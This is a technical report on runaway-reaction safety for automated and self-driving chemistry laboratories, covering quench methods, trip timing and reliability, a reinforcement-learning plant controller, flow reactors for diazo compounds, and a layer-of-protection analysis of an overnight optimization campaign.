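where $T$ is the temperature of the mixture, $T_q$ that of the diluent and $T_f$ the temperature wanted at the end. To bring 50 g of mixture from 120 °C to 60 °C with solvent at 20 °C takes 75 g, so the flask has to be less than half full beforehand. Rowe notes that a production plant would have to shrink its batches to make the room, which costs money. A laboratory can just use a bigger flask.

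Dilution suits a laboratory that keeps changing its chemistry because it works on almost any reaction. Cooling the flask to 60 °C slows the reaction about 64-fold by the usual rule of thumb, and the lower concentration slows it further. Someone still has to check the quench liquid against every solvent and reagent in the search space. Water would have reacted violently with the molten sodium at T2 Laboratories, and a solvent that boils at 66 °C would partly flash into vapour on contact with a mixture at 120 °C.

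An inhibitor needs far less volume because it interferes with the reaction itself. In Rowe's tests it cut the heat output at 150 °C from 1,122 W/kg to 15 W/kg. The reaction doesn't stop, and without cooling the mixture would still warm by about 21 °C an hour, but the reactor's ordinary jacket could remove that heat with oil only 15 °C cooler than the contents. The emergency vent's diameter could also shrink from 59 cm to 19 cm. Without the inhibitor, the vent needed a 110 m³ catch tank, on which the plant had spent £500,000.

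The inhibitor has to match the reaction mechanism, however. The butyl catechol used in these tests works on free-radical polymerizations and would not help in a nitration. An inhibitor also works for longer if it is injected early, and Rowe found a marked difference between injection at 110 °C and at 150 °C.

Dumping drops the hot mixture into a tank of cold liquid. Snee and Cusco expected it to help even if the tank was empty, because the cold steel would absorb heat and the fall would stir in any inhibitor already added. Nitration plants have long used drowning tanks, which are large tanks of water that can take the whole batch. They need a lot of water because diluting strong acid also releases heat. A dump fails if solids have settled over the outlet, and a laboratory that screens unfamiliar recipes may well produce such solids unexpectedly.

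All three methods also need upkeep. HSE tells operators to replenish any agent that deteriorates in storage. A bottle of cold solvent beside a robot can evaporate, or warm up if someone borrows the chiller.

### When the stirrer stops

A quench works only where the inhibitor reaches the reacting mixture. Before the pilot trials, Snee and Cusco ran the same reaction in a 1.5-litre glass vessel. With the stirrer turning at 300 rpm, the temperature began to fall about 10 seconds after they injected inhibitor at 130 °C. In another run, they switched the stirrer off at 126 °C and again injected at 130 °C. The mixture was warming at 30 °C a minute before the injection and 29 °C a minute after it. A video showed the inhibitor's colour staying around the end of the injection pipe. The mixture reached 168 °C before pressure relief, set at 2 bar, ended the runaway.

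In the third pilot trial the stirrer also stopped before the injection, but the quench worked. The stirrer stopped only about 2 seconds before the inhibitor went in, and the liquid kept circulating for roughly 10 seconds after switch-off, long enough for the whole 5-second injection. In the glass vessel, judging by the rate of warming, the gap was more like 8 to 11 seconds, and the reaction was hotter and faster by then. The pilot result therefore doesn't show that larger vessels tolerate stirrer failure better. Even in that trial, temperatures across the liquid differed by 4.1 °C afterwards, compared with 1.5 °C when the stirrer was running at full speed. If the stirrer had failed ten minutes earlier, the result could have been quite different.

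Stirrer failure is also a common cause of runaway reactions, and HSE calls quenching "questionable" as protection in that case. In LOPA terms, the quench is then not independent of the initiating event. Rowe's remedy is to mix in the inhibitor through the injection itself, using high-pressure gas behind the inhibitor or several injection points, though this was still being researched at the time. A laboratory could also dump the flask's contents into a larger volume of cold solvent, so that the fall provides some of the mixing.

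A trip that simply restarts the stirrer can be dangerous, as an incident at the chemical company Ciba shows. Dixon-Jackson, in *Incident During Nitration in a Batch Reactor*, describes a nitration at about 20 °C in which acid flowed slowly into a stirred slurry. At 12:40 a.m. the stirrer was stopped after an oil warning, but the acid kept flowing for about another minute. For the next 55 minutes everything seemed fine, and the temperature rose only from 22.6 °C to 23 °C. Within half an hour of the stirrer restarting, the batch reached 34.9 °C, although the system had no means of heating it and emergency cooling had come on.

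The probable cause was a small pocket of excess acid, which had started a decomposition that moved down through the unstirred slurry at about 25 cm an hour in a band at around 240 °C. Two independent, working thermometers missed it because neither was in the band. Restarting the stirrer stopped the decomposition but spread its heat through the batch. This was harmless after one hour, but Dixon-Jackson calculates that after five hours the batch could have reached 80 °C, with only minutes left before a violent decomposition.

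The recommendations were to stop the acid before the stirrer stops, to drown the batch immediately if stirring fails, and to monitor the stirring itself, since checking motor current or shaft rotation is not enough. The last recommendation is difficult for an automated laboratory to follow because most laboratory stirrers report only motor speed. A program that clears a fault by restarting the stirrer after a long pause would repeat what the Ciba operators did, possibly overnight and after a much longer wait.

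### How much time there is

A quench that would work in principle can still come too late. The usual measure is the time to maximum rate, which HSE defines as the time from the onset of a runaway until it produces heat fastest. If no heat escapes and little reagent is used up along the way, a standard approximation is

$$\text{TMR} = \frac{c_p R T^2}{q\,E_a}.$$

Here $c_p$ is the heat capacity, $R$ the gas constant (8.314 J per mole per kelvin), $T$ the starting temperature in kelvin, $q$ the heat output at that temperature, and $E_a$ the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction rate rises with temperature.

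A mixture that has a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K) and produces 10 W/kg at 120 °C (393 K) begins to warm at 10/2,000 = 0.005 degrees a second. If its activation energy is 100 kJ/mol, warming by $RT^2/E_a$, or about 13 degrees, multiplies the reaction rate by 2.7. At the starting pace, this would take 2,570 seconds, or 43 minutes. But the reaction speeds up as the mixture warms, and by then it has run away completely.

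The same mixture has much less time if the runaway is caught later:

| Temperature at the start | Heat output | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 10 W/kg | 43 minutes |
| 130 °C | 21 W/kg | 21 minutes |
| 140 °C | 44 W/kg | 11 minutes |
| 150 °C | 88 W/kg | 6 minutes |
| 160 °C | 169 W/kg | 3 minutes |
| 180 °C | 574 W/kg | 1 minute |

The trip has to fit its own delays into this time. Suppose the thermometer sits in a metal sleeve and lags by 30 seconds, the logic takes 1 second, the valve 4, the injection 5 and the mixing 20. That makes a minute. Under the same approximation, the heat output after a time $t$ is

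$$q(t) = \frac{q_0}{1 - t/\text{TMR}},$$

where $q_0$ is the output at the start. From 120 °C, the output after a minute has risen from 10 to 10.2 W/kg, and the delay hardly matters. From 160 °C it has risen from 169 to 250 W/kg and the mixture is 6 degrees hotter, which a generous quench could probably still handle. From 180 °C the runaway is over before the quench has mixed in.

A lower trip temperature therefore gains far more time than faster equipment. Tripping at 120 °C instead of 160 °C gains 40 minutes, while a valve that opens in 2 seconds instead of 4 gains only 2 seconds. The earlier trip might even leave time for a person to respond. The lecture notes from Masaryk University also base the probability of a runaway accident on whether enough time remains for emergency measures.

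As with a heater cutoff, a low setting causes more false trips, and a false quench usually ruins the batch. Rowe suggests combining several signals, such as pressure, stirring and whether the temperature rise is accelerating. Acceleration helps distinguish a runaway, which heats faster and faster, from a reactor that an optimizer has deliberately warmed to 115 °C, where the temperature levels off.

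The 43 minutes also apply to only one mixture. A new catalyst that produces ten times the heat at 120 °C leaves about 4 minutes at the same trip setting. In Snee and Cusco's calorimeter, styrene went from 120 °C to 125 °C in 24 seconds, and the injection alone took 5 of those seconds. An optimizer that is allowed to change the catalyst can therefore remove most of the time the trip relies on without proposing a higher temperature.

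The formula can also be badly wrong because it assumes that the whole mixture is at one temperature. For the Ciba batch, the time to maximum rate at 34 °C was about 12 days, but part of the slurry had reached 240 °C within the hour. The formula also overestimates the time for reactions whose products speed them up, because a low heat output at the start does not mean it will stay low.

### The chance that the trip fails

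The industry grades a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

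A trip spends nearly all its life doing nothing, so it can be broken for months before anyone finds out. If dangerous faults appear at a rate $\lambda_D$ and staff test the trip at intervals of $T_i$, a fault remains hidden for half an interval on average. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the resulting approximation:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\lambda_D T_i}{2}.$$

With 0.02 undetected dangerous failures a year and a yearly test, the probability of failure on demand is 0.01, the lowest value in the SIL 1 band. SIL 2 begins just below that.

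The calculation applies to each component, and when every component must work, the results roughly add up. If the sensor fails dangerously 0.02 times a year, the logic 0.002 times and the quench valve 0.04 times, testing everything yearly gives 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.031, which is SIL 1. Staff might instead warm the sensor every year and check that the alarm light comes on, but never open the quench valve because that would flood the reactor. After five years, the valve alone contributes 0.04 × 5/2 = 0.1, and the system no longer reaches SIL 1. A proper test has to show that cold liquid arrives, for example in an empty flask.

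Such tests are easy to run on small equipment. Between campaigns, a robot could dip the trip's thermocouple in a hot bath and weigh the solvent that comes out. For a component that fails 0.02 times a year, monthly testing would lower the calculated average probability of failure on demand to about 0.0008, which is in the SIL 3 band. That calculation doesn't justify a SIL 3 rating for a thermocouple and a solenoid valve on a bench, because the formula leaves out faults that the test can't reveal, and the standards also set requirements for design and management.

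HSE also limits the formula to trips that are rarely needed, at most once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. An optimizer could easily break this condition. If a campaign pushes the reactor to its trip point every week, a broken trip will be needed long before the annual test can reveal the fault. With 0.02 dangerous failures a year, the laboratory should then expect an accident about once in 50 years per reactor, and the annual test hardly reduces that rate. Frequent trips are therefore a reason to narrow the optimizer's range, even if the trip works every time.

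For critical duties, HSE recommends voting, in which the system compares several sensors. If any two of three thermometers can trip the system, one faulty reading can neither cause a quench nor prevent one. If each thermometer averages 0.02 undetected failures a year and is tested yearly, the average chance that at least two have failed is about 0.0004. But if one failure in 20 affects all three, because polymer has coated them or a technician has calibrated them against the same bad reference, that adds about 0.0005. Extra thermometers do little to reduce the risk of shared failures, so a pressure sensor would probably help more than a fourth thermometer.

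Many laboratory trips will never reach SIL 1. Wood writes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that the standards cover systems that reduce risk more than tenfold, and that there is very little guidance for weaker systems that still contribute to safety. A home-made trip with a spare thermocouple and a relay is probably one of these weaker systems. It is still worth building, but a LOPA shouldn't credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 100.

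### Safety logic is often software too

HSE suggests hard-wired trips for critical quench systems, and a few relays are enough for one thermometer and two valves. Larger plants generally use a programmable safety controller, which runs software. The verified safety program for laboratories discussed earlier would be similar. It would be inconsistent to distrust a limit in the optimizer because it is software but trust a safety controller without asking what makes it different.

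The most important difference is that the safety controller has its own processor, sensors, power supply and valves, so it keeps running if the laboratory's software crashes or gets a bad update.

Restricting changes keeps it that way, because a new limit needs a review, a test and often the key at the cabinet. That protection depends on people leaving the key in the right position, and attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in 2017. A laboratory should preferably let its planner read the trip's status but give it no connection for writing to the trip.

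Certification means that an outside body has examined the controller's design, failure rates and software development process. The controller usually also tests itself and moves to the safe state when it finds a fault, so fewer failures remain hidden until the next proof test. Certification does not cover whether someone has entered the right limit for a new catalyst.

### A learning controller at Yokkaichi

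A learning algorithm has directly moved the valves of a production unit at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years, with the conventional safeguards still in place beneath it. The plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. In one distillation column, the liquid level had to stay steady while the column used as much waste heat as possible. The existing automatic controls could not manage both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

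Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, replaced the manual adjustments with a reinforcement-learning controller, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. It trained on a simulator. For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the controller ran the valves itself for 840 hours. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant formally adopted the controller after about a year of testing, and that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control.

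According to Yokogawa (2022), the existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in service during the 35-day run, and staff had a planned response in case the AI system malfunctioned. The plant's control system also worked with separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Control Global adds that fixed rules limited what the program could do and that the ordinary alarms remained active. Operators could switch the program off and return to conventional control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the AI model was never the only safety barrier.

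The operators took the last option seriously. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it. That is understandable after years of good results, but the people most likely to notice something odd now expect odd valve movements.

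These accounts come from the seller and its customer, who report no problem with the model in over four years. This is good evidence that a learning controller can work above a plant's existing safety system without interfering with it, but much weaker evidence that the safety system would stop a bad decision, since nobody reports that it ever had to. The column was also an easier case than most self-driving laboratories because it has operators on hand and separates the same few substances every day, so engineers could set the interlocks once.

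The staff would like to use the controller next in the downstream polymerization plant, but they expect that to be difficult. The limits there would have to cover a reaction that can heat itself, and the staff would need to check the trip settings against the time to maximum rate before the controller moved any valves.

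## Autonomous flow reactors and the case for making the hazard small

Trips, quenches and relief devices deal with energy already in the vessel. A laboratory can also limit how much energy is there to begin with. Many self-driving laboratories use a flow reactor, a narrow tube or channel through which pumps continuously push the reagents. It may hold only a millilitre or two at any moment. With so little material to react, the laboratory would seem to need few interlocks.

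Flow reactors are common enough for this argument to matter. Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions*, closely link the method's rise in chemistry to automated flow platforms. One of its earliest uses on real reactions, in 2018, was in continuous flow.

### A platform for unstable compounds

A diazo compound has a pair of nitrogen atoms that can break away as gas, leaving a very reactive fragment. This makes diazo compounds useful for building other molecules but dangerous to store. Diazoacetonitrile, for example, is 63% nitrogen by weight. Bošković, Loebbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Diazoacetonitrile*, report that attempts to repeat its original 1898 synthesis ended in violent explosions. They warn against ever handling it pure or in highly concentrated solution.

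Their group, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology in Germany, first made diazoacetonitrile in flow without an optimizer. Pumps fed two water-based reagents and a solvent, dichloromethane, into a 1.4 mL glass channel, 86 cm long and about 0.5 mm wide, in a water bath. The diazoacetonitrile formed in the water and passed into the dichloromethane, where it is more stable. The researchers tried temperatures from 35 to 70 °C, pressures from 1.4 to 6.9 bar, and residence times (how long the mixture spends in the channel) from 35 to 210 seconds, or up to 420 seconds after they doubled the reactor's volume.

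The group then automated the search in *Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis* (Araya Vargas, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2026). A Bayesian optimizer chose the temperature, residence time, pressure and acid concentration, while an in-line infrared spectrometer monitored the reaction. Within a few hours, the platform found the best conditions for all three diazo compounds tested. For diazoacetonitrile, the best residence time fell from 62 to 21 seconds and the score improved by 27.3%.

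Those 21 seconds are shorter than any residence time in the earlier study. The equipment and scoring may have differed, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. But an optimizer can evidently move within a single afternoon to conditions outside the range where people have experience.

For a second compound, trifluoromethyl diazomethane, only a narrow range of acid concentrations worked well. The acid helps both to form the compound and to destroy it. An optimizer searching for the edges of that range has to run some experiments in which the product decomposes and gives off gas. The likely result in a channel this small is a poor yield, but the same search would be reckless in a large flask.

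Araya Vargas and colleagues report that real-time monitoring of temperature and pressure keeps the platform within preset limits. A fixed range on the optimizer's variables cannot ensure this, because a blocked channel can raise the pressure during a permitted experiment. Under layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), such monitoring counts as an independent layer only if it has its own sensors and can stop the pumps and the heating without relying on the program that runs the experiments.

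### One millilitre and one litre

A worked example shows why the case for small reactors is strong. The chemical hazard database run by NOAA, a US agency, associates 160 to 180 kJ per mole with the diazo group in its entry on diazonium salts, a related class. The example uses 170 kJ per mole, a 1 mol/L solution and a heat capacity of 2 kJ per litre per kelvin. The table compares a millilitre of this solution in a tube 1 mm wide with a litre in a round flask.

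| | 1 mL in the tube | 1 L in the flask |
|---|---|---|
| Energy if everything decomposes | 170 J | 170 kJ |
| Nitrogen released, at room temperature | 24 mL | 24 L |
| Temperature rise if no heat escapes | 85 °C | 85 °C |
| Wall area per litre of contents | 4 m² | 0.048 m² |

The energy in the tube would warm a cup of coffee by less than a fifth of a degree, while that in the flask would bring half a litre of cold water to the boil.

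The potential temperature rise is the same in both, but the tube is safer because it loses heat faster through its wall. A tube of diameter $d$ has a surface-to-volume ratio of $4/d$, or 4,000 per metre at 1 mm. A sphere has a ratio of $6/d$, or 48 per metre for a one-litre sphere 12.4 cm across. The tube therefore has about 80 times as much wall area per millilitre.

Suppose the reaction produces 500 W per litre, and each square metre of wall passes 200 W for every degree that the contents are warmer than the coolant. The tube would lose that heat with its contents only 0.6 degrees warmer than the coolant. The flask's contents would have to be 52 degrees warmer, and at that temperature the reaction would be running more than 30 times as fast.

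Walls can also stop explosions that spread through short-lived reactive fragments called radicals, because many radicals lose their reactivity when they hit a surface. *Safety assessment in development and operation of modular continuous-flow processes* (Kockmann, Thenée and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of hydrogen burning over platinum. Explosive behaviour began at 420 °C in a reactor 1 m across, but not until 750 °C in a reactor 1 mm across. The wall material matters too, since stainless steel can speed up the decomposition of peroxides.

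Flow reactors can also limit how long a dangerous substance exists. Kockmann and colleagues describe a process that makes hydrazoic acid, which is explosive and very poisonous, and turns it into a stable product in the next step, so the acid is never stored. Sodium nitrite destroys whatever is left.

A small channel has one important advantage over an optimizer-level bound, because a software error can raise a temperature limit but cannot enlarge a 1.4 mL channel. In LOPA terms, the small volume makes the consequence less severe, so some scenarios may need no further protection layers. The volume is not itself a protection layer, since it does not stop the event.

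However, the hazard shrinks less than the reactor volume does. Kockmann and colleagues note that the power of an explosion grows with the cube root of the mass, and engineers use the same rule for the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage. Going from a litre to a millilitre therefore cuts the energy a thousandfold but the reach of the blast only tenfold, so a hand next to a glass channel is still at risk.

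### A tenth of a millilitre at Argonne

A self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois works with even smaller amounts. Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the path to autonomy* how they built it to find solvents in which charged battery materials last. A robot fills 384-well plastic plates with about 0.1 mL of solution per well, and optical readers in a nitrogen-filled glovebox track the colour of each solution as the charged material decays. Two readers can handle 768 samples a week.

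The nitrogen keeps air from ruining the measurements, and it also deprives spilled solvent of the oxygen it needs to burn. At the concentration in the example above, one well would hold 17 J, which is about the strongest case for relying on small volume to limit the hazard from a reaction that overheats.

Robertson and colleagues report mechanical and material problems that a temperature cutoff would not have helped with. A misaligned robot once picked up the whole plate while trying to draw more liquid, which they cite as a reminder of how important safety checks are. Solvents also damaged the plates. Methyl isobutyl ketone dissolved polystyrene almost at once, and the well holding ethyl methyl carbonate, one of the most common battery solvents, turned black within ten days. A plate that passes a ten-minute test may therefore still leak during a weeks-long campaign.

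The article does not mention trips, relief devices or interlocks, but it is about designing experiments, so the omission is not evidence that the laboratory lacked them.

Much of the handling also took place outside the wells. People had to obtain and prepare about 150 chemicals by hand, on what Robertson and colleagues call a "punishing weekly schedule". They warn that as automated experiments speed up, the remaining manual tasks can tire the staff. If each chemical came in a 100 mL bottle, tired staff had to open bottles holding 15 litres in total.

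### The bottles at both ends

A flow reactor also has bottles at both ends, usually much larger than the reactor. In the 2024 Fraunhofer setup, a residence time of 210 seconds in 1.4 mL corresponds to a total flow of 0.4 mL per minute, half of it dichloromethane. Over a 12-hour night, 144 mL of dichloromethane would leave the reactor with the diazo compound dissolved in it. At the example's concentration of 1 mol/L, the collection bottle would hold about 24 kJ, more than 100 times as much as the reactor, and would have none of the reactor's cooling advantages.

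In a reactor of fixed size, cutting the residence time from 62 to 21 seconds nearly triples the flow, so the bottle fills faster. An optimizer that scores throughput will tend to favor shorter residence times. Ethyl diazoacetate, the third compound that Araya Vargas and colleagues tested, showed a trade-off between yield and throughput.

Kockmann and colleagues warn that if the residence time is too short, most of the reagent leaves the reactor unreacted and may react in the collection bottle. A failed heater can have the same effect. If the water bath cools to room temperature overnight, the reagents pass through nearly unchanged and accumulate in the uncooled bottle. The thermometer on the reactor would show a safely low temperature throughout.

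Sending the product straight into another reaction avoids storing it, provided that the second reaction works. *Continuous Process to Safely Manufacture an Aryldiazoacetate and Its Direct Use* (2022) describes a flow step that runs at 30 °C, well below the 57 °C at which the diazo compound begins to decompose. The product goes directly into a vessel where a rhodium-catalyzed reaction consumes it. The designers chose the starting material and the base to make the low temperature possible, so the safety came from the chemistry as well as the reactor's small size. In any such arrangement, the feed has to stop when the second reaction does, because if the catalyst failed, the diazo compound would build up in the second vessel while the flow reactor ran normally.

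An explosion can also travel from the channel to the bottles. Kockmann and colleagues recommend check valves, which let liquid through in only one direction, and a stream that quenches the mixture as it leaves. A narrow tube may not stop an explosion by itself. To stop one in a mixture of ethene and oxygen, the channel would have to be less than 0.1 mm wide, a fifth of the width of the Fraunhofer channel.

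The simplest remedy is to use smaller bottles. A three-hour campaign at 0.4 mL per minute needs only 72 mL of liquid, and if the laboratory sets out no more than that, no program can use more. If the experiment needs only the measurement, the laboratory can also put a liquid that destroys the product in the collection bottle before the run.

### When the tube blocks

Clogging is a hazard in flow reactors but not in open flasks. Johnson, García-Losada and colleagues note that solids often clog the channels of research-scale flow reactors. They built a chain of small stirred tanks that can handle solids and optimized reactions in it automatically. A stirred tank has less wall per millilitre than a narrow tube, so it cools the reaction less effectively.

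If a tube blocks and the pump keeps running, the pressure can rise quickly even without a runaway reaction. Organic solvents shrink by about 0.01% for each additional bar. With 5 mL of liquid between the pump and the blockage, a flow of 0.4 mL per minute adds 0.13% to the volume every second, so the pressure rises by about 13 bar a second if the tubing is rigid. Plastic tubing expands slightly and gas bubbles compress, so the pressure may take a minute or more to build.

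A back-pressure regulator does not relieve the pressure that builds up behind a blockage. It is a valve at the outlet, often closed by a spring, that keeps the solvent from boiling by letting liquid out only above a set pressure. Dichloromethane normally boils at about 40 °C, but the Fraunhofer group could run it at 70 °C by holding the pressure at 2.8 bar or more. If the tube blocks upstream of the regulator, the excess pressure never reaches it, and solids can also collect in the regulator and block it.

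Bošković and colleagues seem to use "pressure relief valve" and "back-pressure valve" for the same part, a 100 psi (6.9 bar) valve that held the operating pressure. They do not mention a separate relief device or trip, although the laboratory may have had both. They changed the pressure by fitting a different valve. An autonomous platform that varies the pressure presumably uses a regulator that software can adjust, so the limit can be changed in software without replacing a part.

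Many pumps have a pressure limit of their own, with a sensor and firmware that stop the motor. A syringe pump also has a physical limit, because its motor can push only so hard. The highest pressure it can produce is

$$P = \frac{F}{A},$$

where $F$ is the greatest force on the plunger and $A$ the plunger's area. A force of 200 N on a plunger of 1 cm² gives 20 bar. On a narrower syringe of 0.2 cm² it gives 100 bar. A technician who fits the narrower syringe to get a more accurate dose has raised the maximum pressure fivefold, and nothing in the software needs to have changed.

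Stopping the pump does not relieve pressure caused by gas. One millilitre of the example solution can release 24 mL of nitrogen, which reaches about 24 bar if the outlet is blocked and the gas has only a millilitre of space. The reactor therefore needs a relief valve or a small bursting disc on a side branch. Sizing it is easier than for a large vessel, but the designer still needs to know how fast the gas forms. Baldan, Blauth and colleagues measured both the gas flow and the heat for diazoacetonitrile in a flow calorimeter.

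The position of the relief device also matters. If it is between the pump and the check valve that protects the feed bottle, the valve stops gas from the reactor from reaching it. The relief device has to be on the reactor's side of the check valve, where it is more likely to clog.

| Device | What it does | Does it work if the control software is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded back-pressure regulator | Holds the operating pressure | Yes, but it cannot relieve a blockage upstream |
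| Regulator set by software | The same, at a pressure the program chooses | No |
| Pressure limit in the pump | Stops the motor | Only if the software cannot change or disable the limit |
| Separate pressure switch | Cuts the pump's power | Yes, if it has its own sensor |
| Relief valve or bursting disc | Lets liquid or gas out to a catch vessel | Yes |
| Check valve | Stops backward flow | Yes |

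A pressure switch should also trip on low pressure. If a fitting comes loose, the pressure falls but the pump keeps running. At 0.4 mL per minute, it would spill 288 mL onto the bench in a 12-hour night, about 200 times what the reactor holds.

### More hours, more blockages

The review *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools* lists a reduced need for constant human oversight among the benefits of self-optimizing flow reactors. The same automation lets a reactor run for far more hours, which increases the chance that something will go wrong.

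Suppose a tube blocks once every 200 hours of running. A chemist who uses it for 250 hours a year will have about one blockage a year and will often notice the pressure rising. An autonomous platform that runs it for 6,000 hours a year will have 30. If the pump's pressure limit fails in one blockage out of 100, the chemist can expect a burst tube about once in 80 years, even if they never notice the pressure rising, while the platform can be expected to have one about every three years. An optimizer may also cause more blockages per hour, because raising the concentration is a common way to increase output and makes solids more likely to form.

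If a tube holding 1.4 mL bursts with nobody in the room, the spill is mostly a cleaning job. The small volume provides most of the protection, but a safety trip has to stop the pumps to keep the spill small.

### Where scaling up removes the protection

A laboratory that finds good conditions usually wants more product, and the obvious step is a wider tube. Making it ten times as wide at the same length and residence time gives 100 times the output, but only a tenth as much wall per millilitre. Heat from the middle also has farther to travel. If it reaches the wall only by conduction, the theory of thermal explosions gives the greatest diameter at which the contents can hold a steady temperature:

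$$d_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{8\,k\,\theta}{q}}.$$

Here $k$ is the thermal conductivity of the liquid, $q$ is the heat output per unit volume at the temperature of the wall, and $\theta$ is the warming that multiplies the reaction rate by 2.7, about 14 degrees by the usual rule of thumb. For a typical organic solvent, with $k$ = 0.15 W per metre per kelvin, the results are as follows:

| Heat output | Greatest diameter |
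|---|---|
| 500 W/L | 6 mm |
| 5,000 W/L | 2 mm |
| 50,000 W/L | 0.6 mm |

These figures are cautious because mixing inside the tube allows a larger diameter and the formula ignores the reagent that the reaction uses up. But for a vigorous reaction, widening the tube from 1 mm to 6 mm can remove the protection while the equipment still looks tiny. A more active catalyst can remove it without any change to the tube. At 1 mm the limit is about 17,000 W/L, and an optimizer that raises the heat output past that removes the protection just as scaling up the reactor would.

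Running many narrow tubes side by side preserves the cooling, but a hundred 1.4 mL channels hold 140 mL in total and probably share a collection bottle. Blockages also become harder to detect. If one pump feeds all 100 channels and one clogs, the other 99 carry its flow and the pressure rises by only about 1%. The pump's pressure limit will not trip, and the mixture in the clogged channel stays at reaction temperature for the rest of the campaign.

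Larger flow reactors therefore come with the safety systems that seemed unnecessary for a small one. cpp's *Safe scale up with exothermic reactions*, a trade-press description of a reactor from the manufacturer Fluitec, advertises a control system and three protection levels with a safety integrity level (SIL) rating.

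## A layer-of-protection analysis of an overnight optimization campaign

Whether a safety integrity level (SIL) rating like the one advertised for that flow reactor is good enough depends on how often the equipment will need the safeguard and how much harm is tolerable. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) works this out for one cause and one consequence at a time:

$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_{\text{start}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3.$$

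Here $f_{\text{start}}$ is the number of times a year the initiating event happens. Each $P$ is either the probability that a protection layer fails or the probability of some other condition for harm, such as a person standing nearby.

### The reactor and its figures

Suppose an optimizer runs a 1-litre reactor overnight in a university laboratory. A pump slowly feeds in one reagent while coolant circulates through a jacket. A safety trip with its own thermometer stops the feed and the heater and injects a cold quench. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens into a catch tank. The laboratory wants to limit the risk of the vessel bursting and seriously injuring someone to once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 times a year. At that rate, a university with 1,000 such reactors would expect one serious injury a century.

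All the figures for this reactor are illustrative, but published guidance gives typical values to check them against. Much of that guidance comes from *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the 2001 book that set out the method. *Improving the Safety in Academic Research Laboratories* (Gasparotto, 2023) applies LOPA to a real university pilot plant. In a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, its president, Ed Marszal, explains IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. He sits on a committee that develops the standard.

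| Input | Illustrative value | Published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 0.1 a year | About 0.1 a year is the lowest rate IEC 61511 lets an analyst assume for an ordinary control system (Kenexis) |
| Optimizer or its software sends a hazardous condition | 1 a year | 1 a year for human error in a task done at least weekly (Gasparotto) |
| Trip fails | 0.1 | 0.1 for an interlock (Gasparotto) |
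| Relief fails | 0.01 | 0.01 for one relief valve, 0.1 if a block valve could cut it off (Bridges and colleagues) |
| Someone is present | 0.1 | 0.1 for an area that people occupy less than an hour a day (Bridges and colleagues) |

The figure for hazardous conditions is the weakest, because it describes people rather than optimizers. The others hold only under certain conditions.

Pressure relief works only if the path to the catch tank is open. Several companies compared records and found that relief valves themselves had failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02, while the probability that somebody had mistakenly left a block valve closed, despite a tag marking it open, was 0.01 to 0.04. Bridges and colleagues therefore assign a failure probability of 0.1 to a relief valve with a block valve on its line, until independent audits or better hardware justify a lower figure. A student could make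 the same mistake by closing a tap on the vent line to stop a smell.

The trip's failure probability has to account for everything that could disable it, including a bypass that someone forgot to remove. *Developing a risk index for pilot and research-scale process operations* (Mocellin, Bernareggi and Pirola, 2026) notes that staff may temporarily disable safeguards during commissioning and tests. If the trip is bypassed on one night in ten, its failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

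### When the cooling fails

In the first scenario, the optimizer has proposed a perfectly ordinary experiment and the coolant pump seizes. The result is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001\ \text{a year}.$$

This meets the target exactly, with no margin. The optimizer's bound does not appear in the calculation because the proposed condition was within the limits. (A bound that kept the energy in the vessel low enough would remove the scenario altogether.)

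The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 probability that someone is in the room. Bridges and colleagues set this probability to 1 if the response to an alarm is to go to the equipment. If the reactor alerts a student at 3 a.m. and the student comes in, the expected rate of injury is therefore ten times the target. They observe that lower estimates have usually proved wrong in real catastrophes, because the people trying to fix the problem were there. The explosions at Louisville and Jacksonville fit this pattern. A lock that keeps the door shut while the reactor is hot would justify the 0.1 much better than an assumption that students stay away overnight.

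An analyst can also count only the hours when a cooling failure is dangerous, but Bridges and colleagues accept this only if someone confirms that the cooling works before each critical period begins. Suppose the laboratory runs 200 batches a year, each with two critical hours. That is 400 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 5%, so multiplying by this fraction would make the estimated risk about 20 times lower. Bridges and colleagues call doing this without the check a very dangerous misuse of LOPA, because the pump may have failed earlier without anyone noticing, leaving the next batch to enter its critical period with no cooling. Automation has an advantage here, since a program can check the coolant's flow and temperature before every batch, while a bored person might skip a check.

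### When the optimizer sends the hazard

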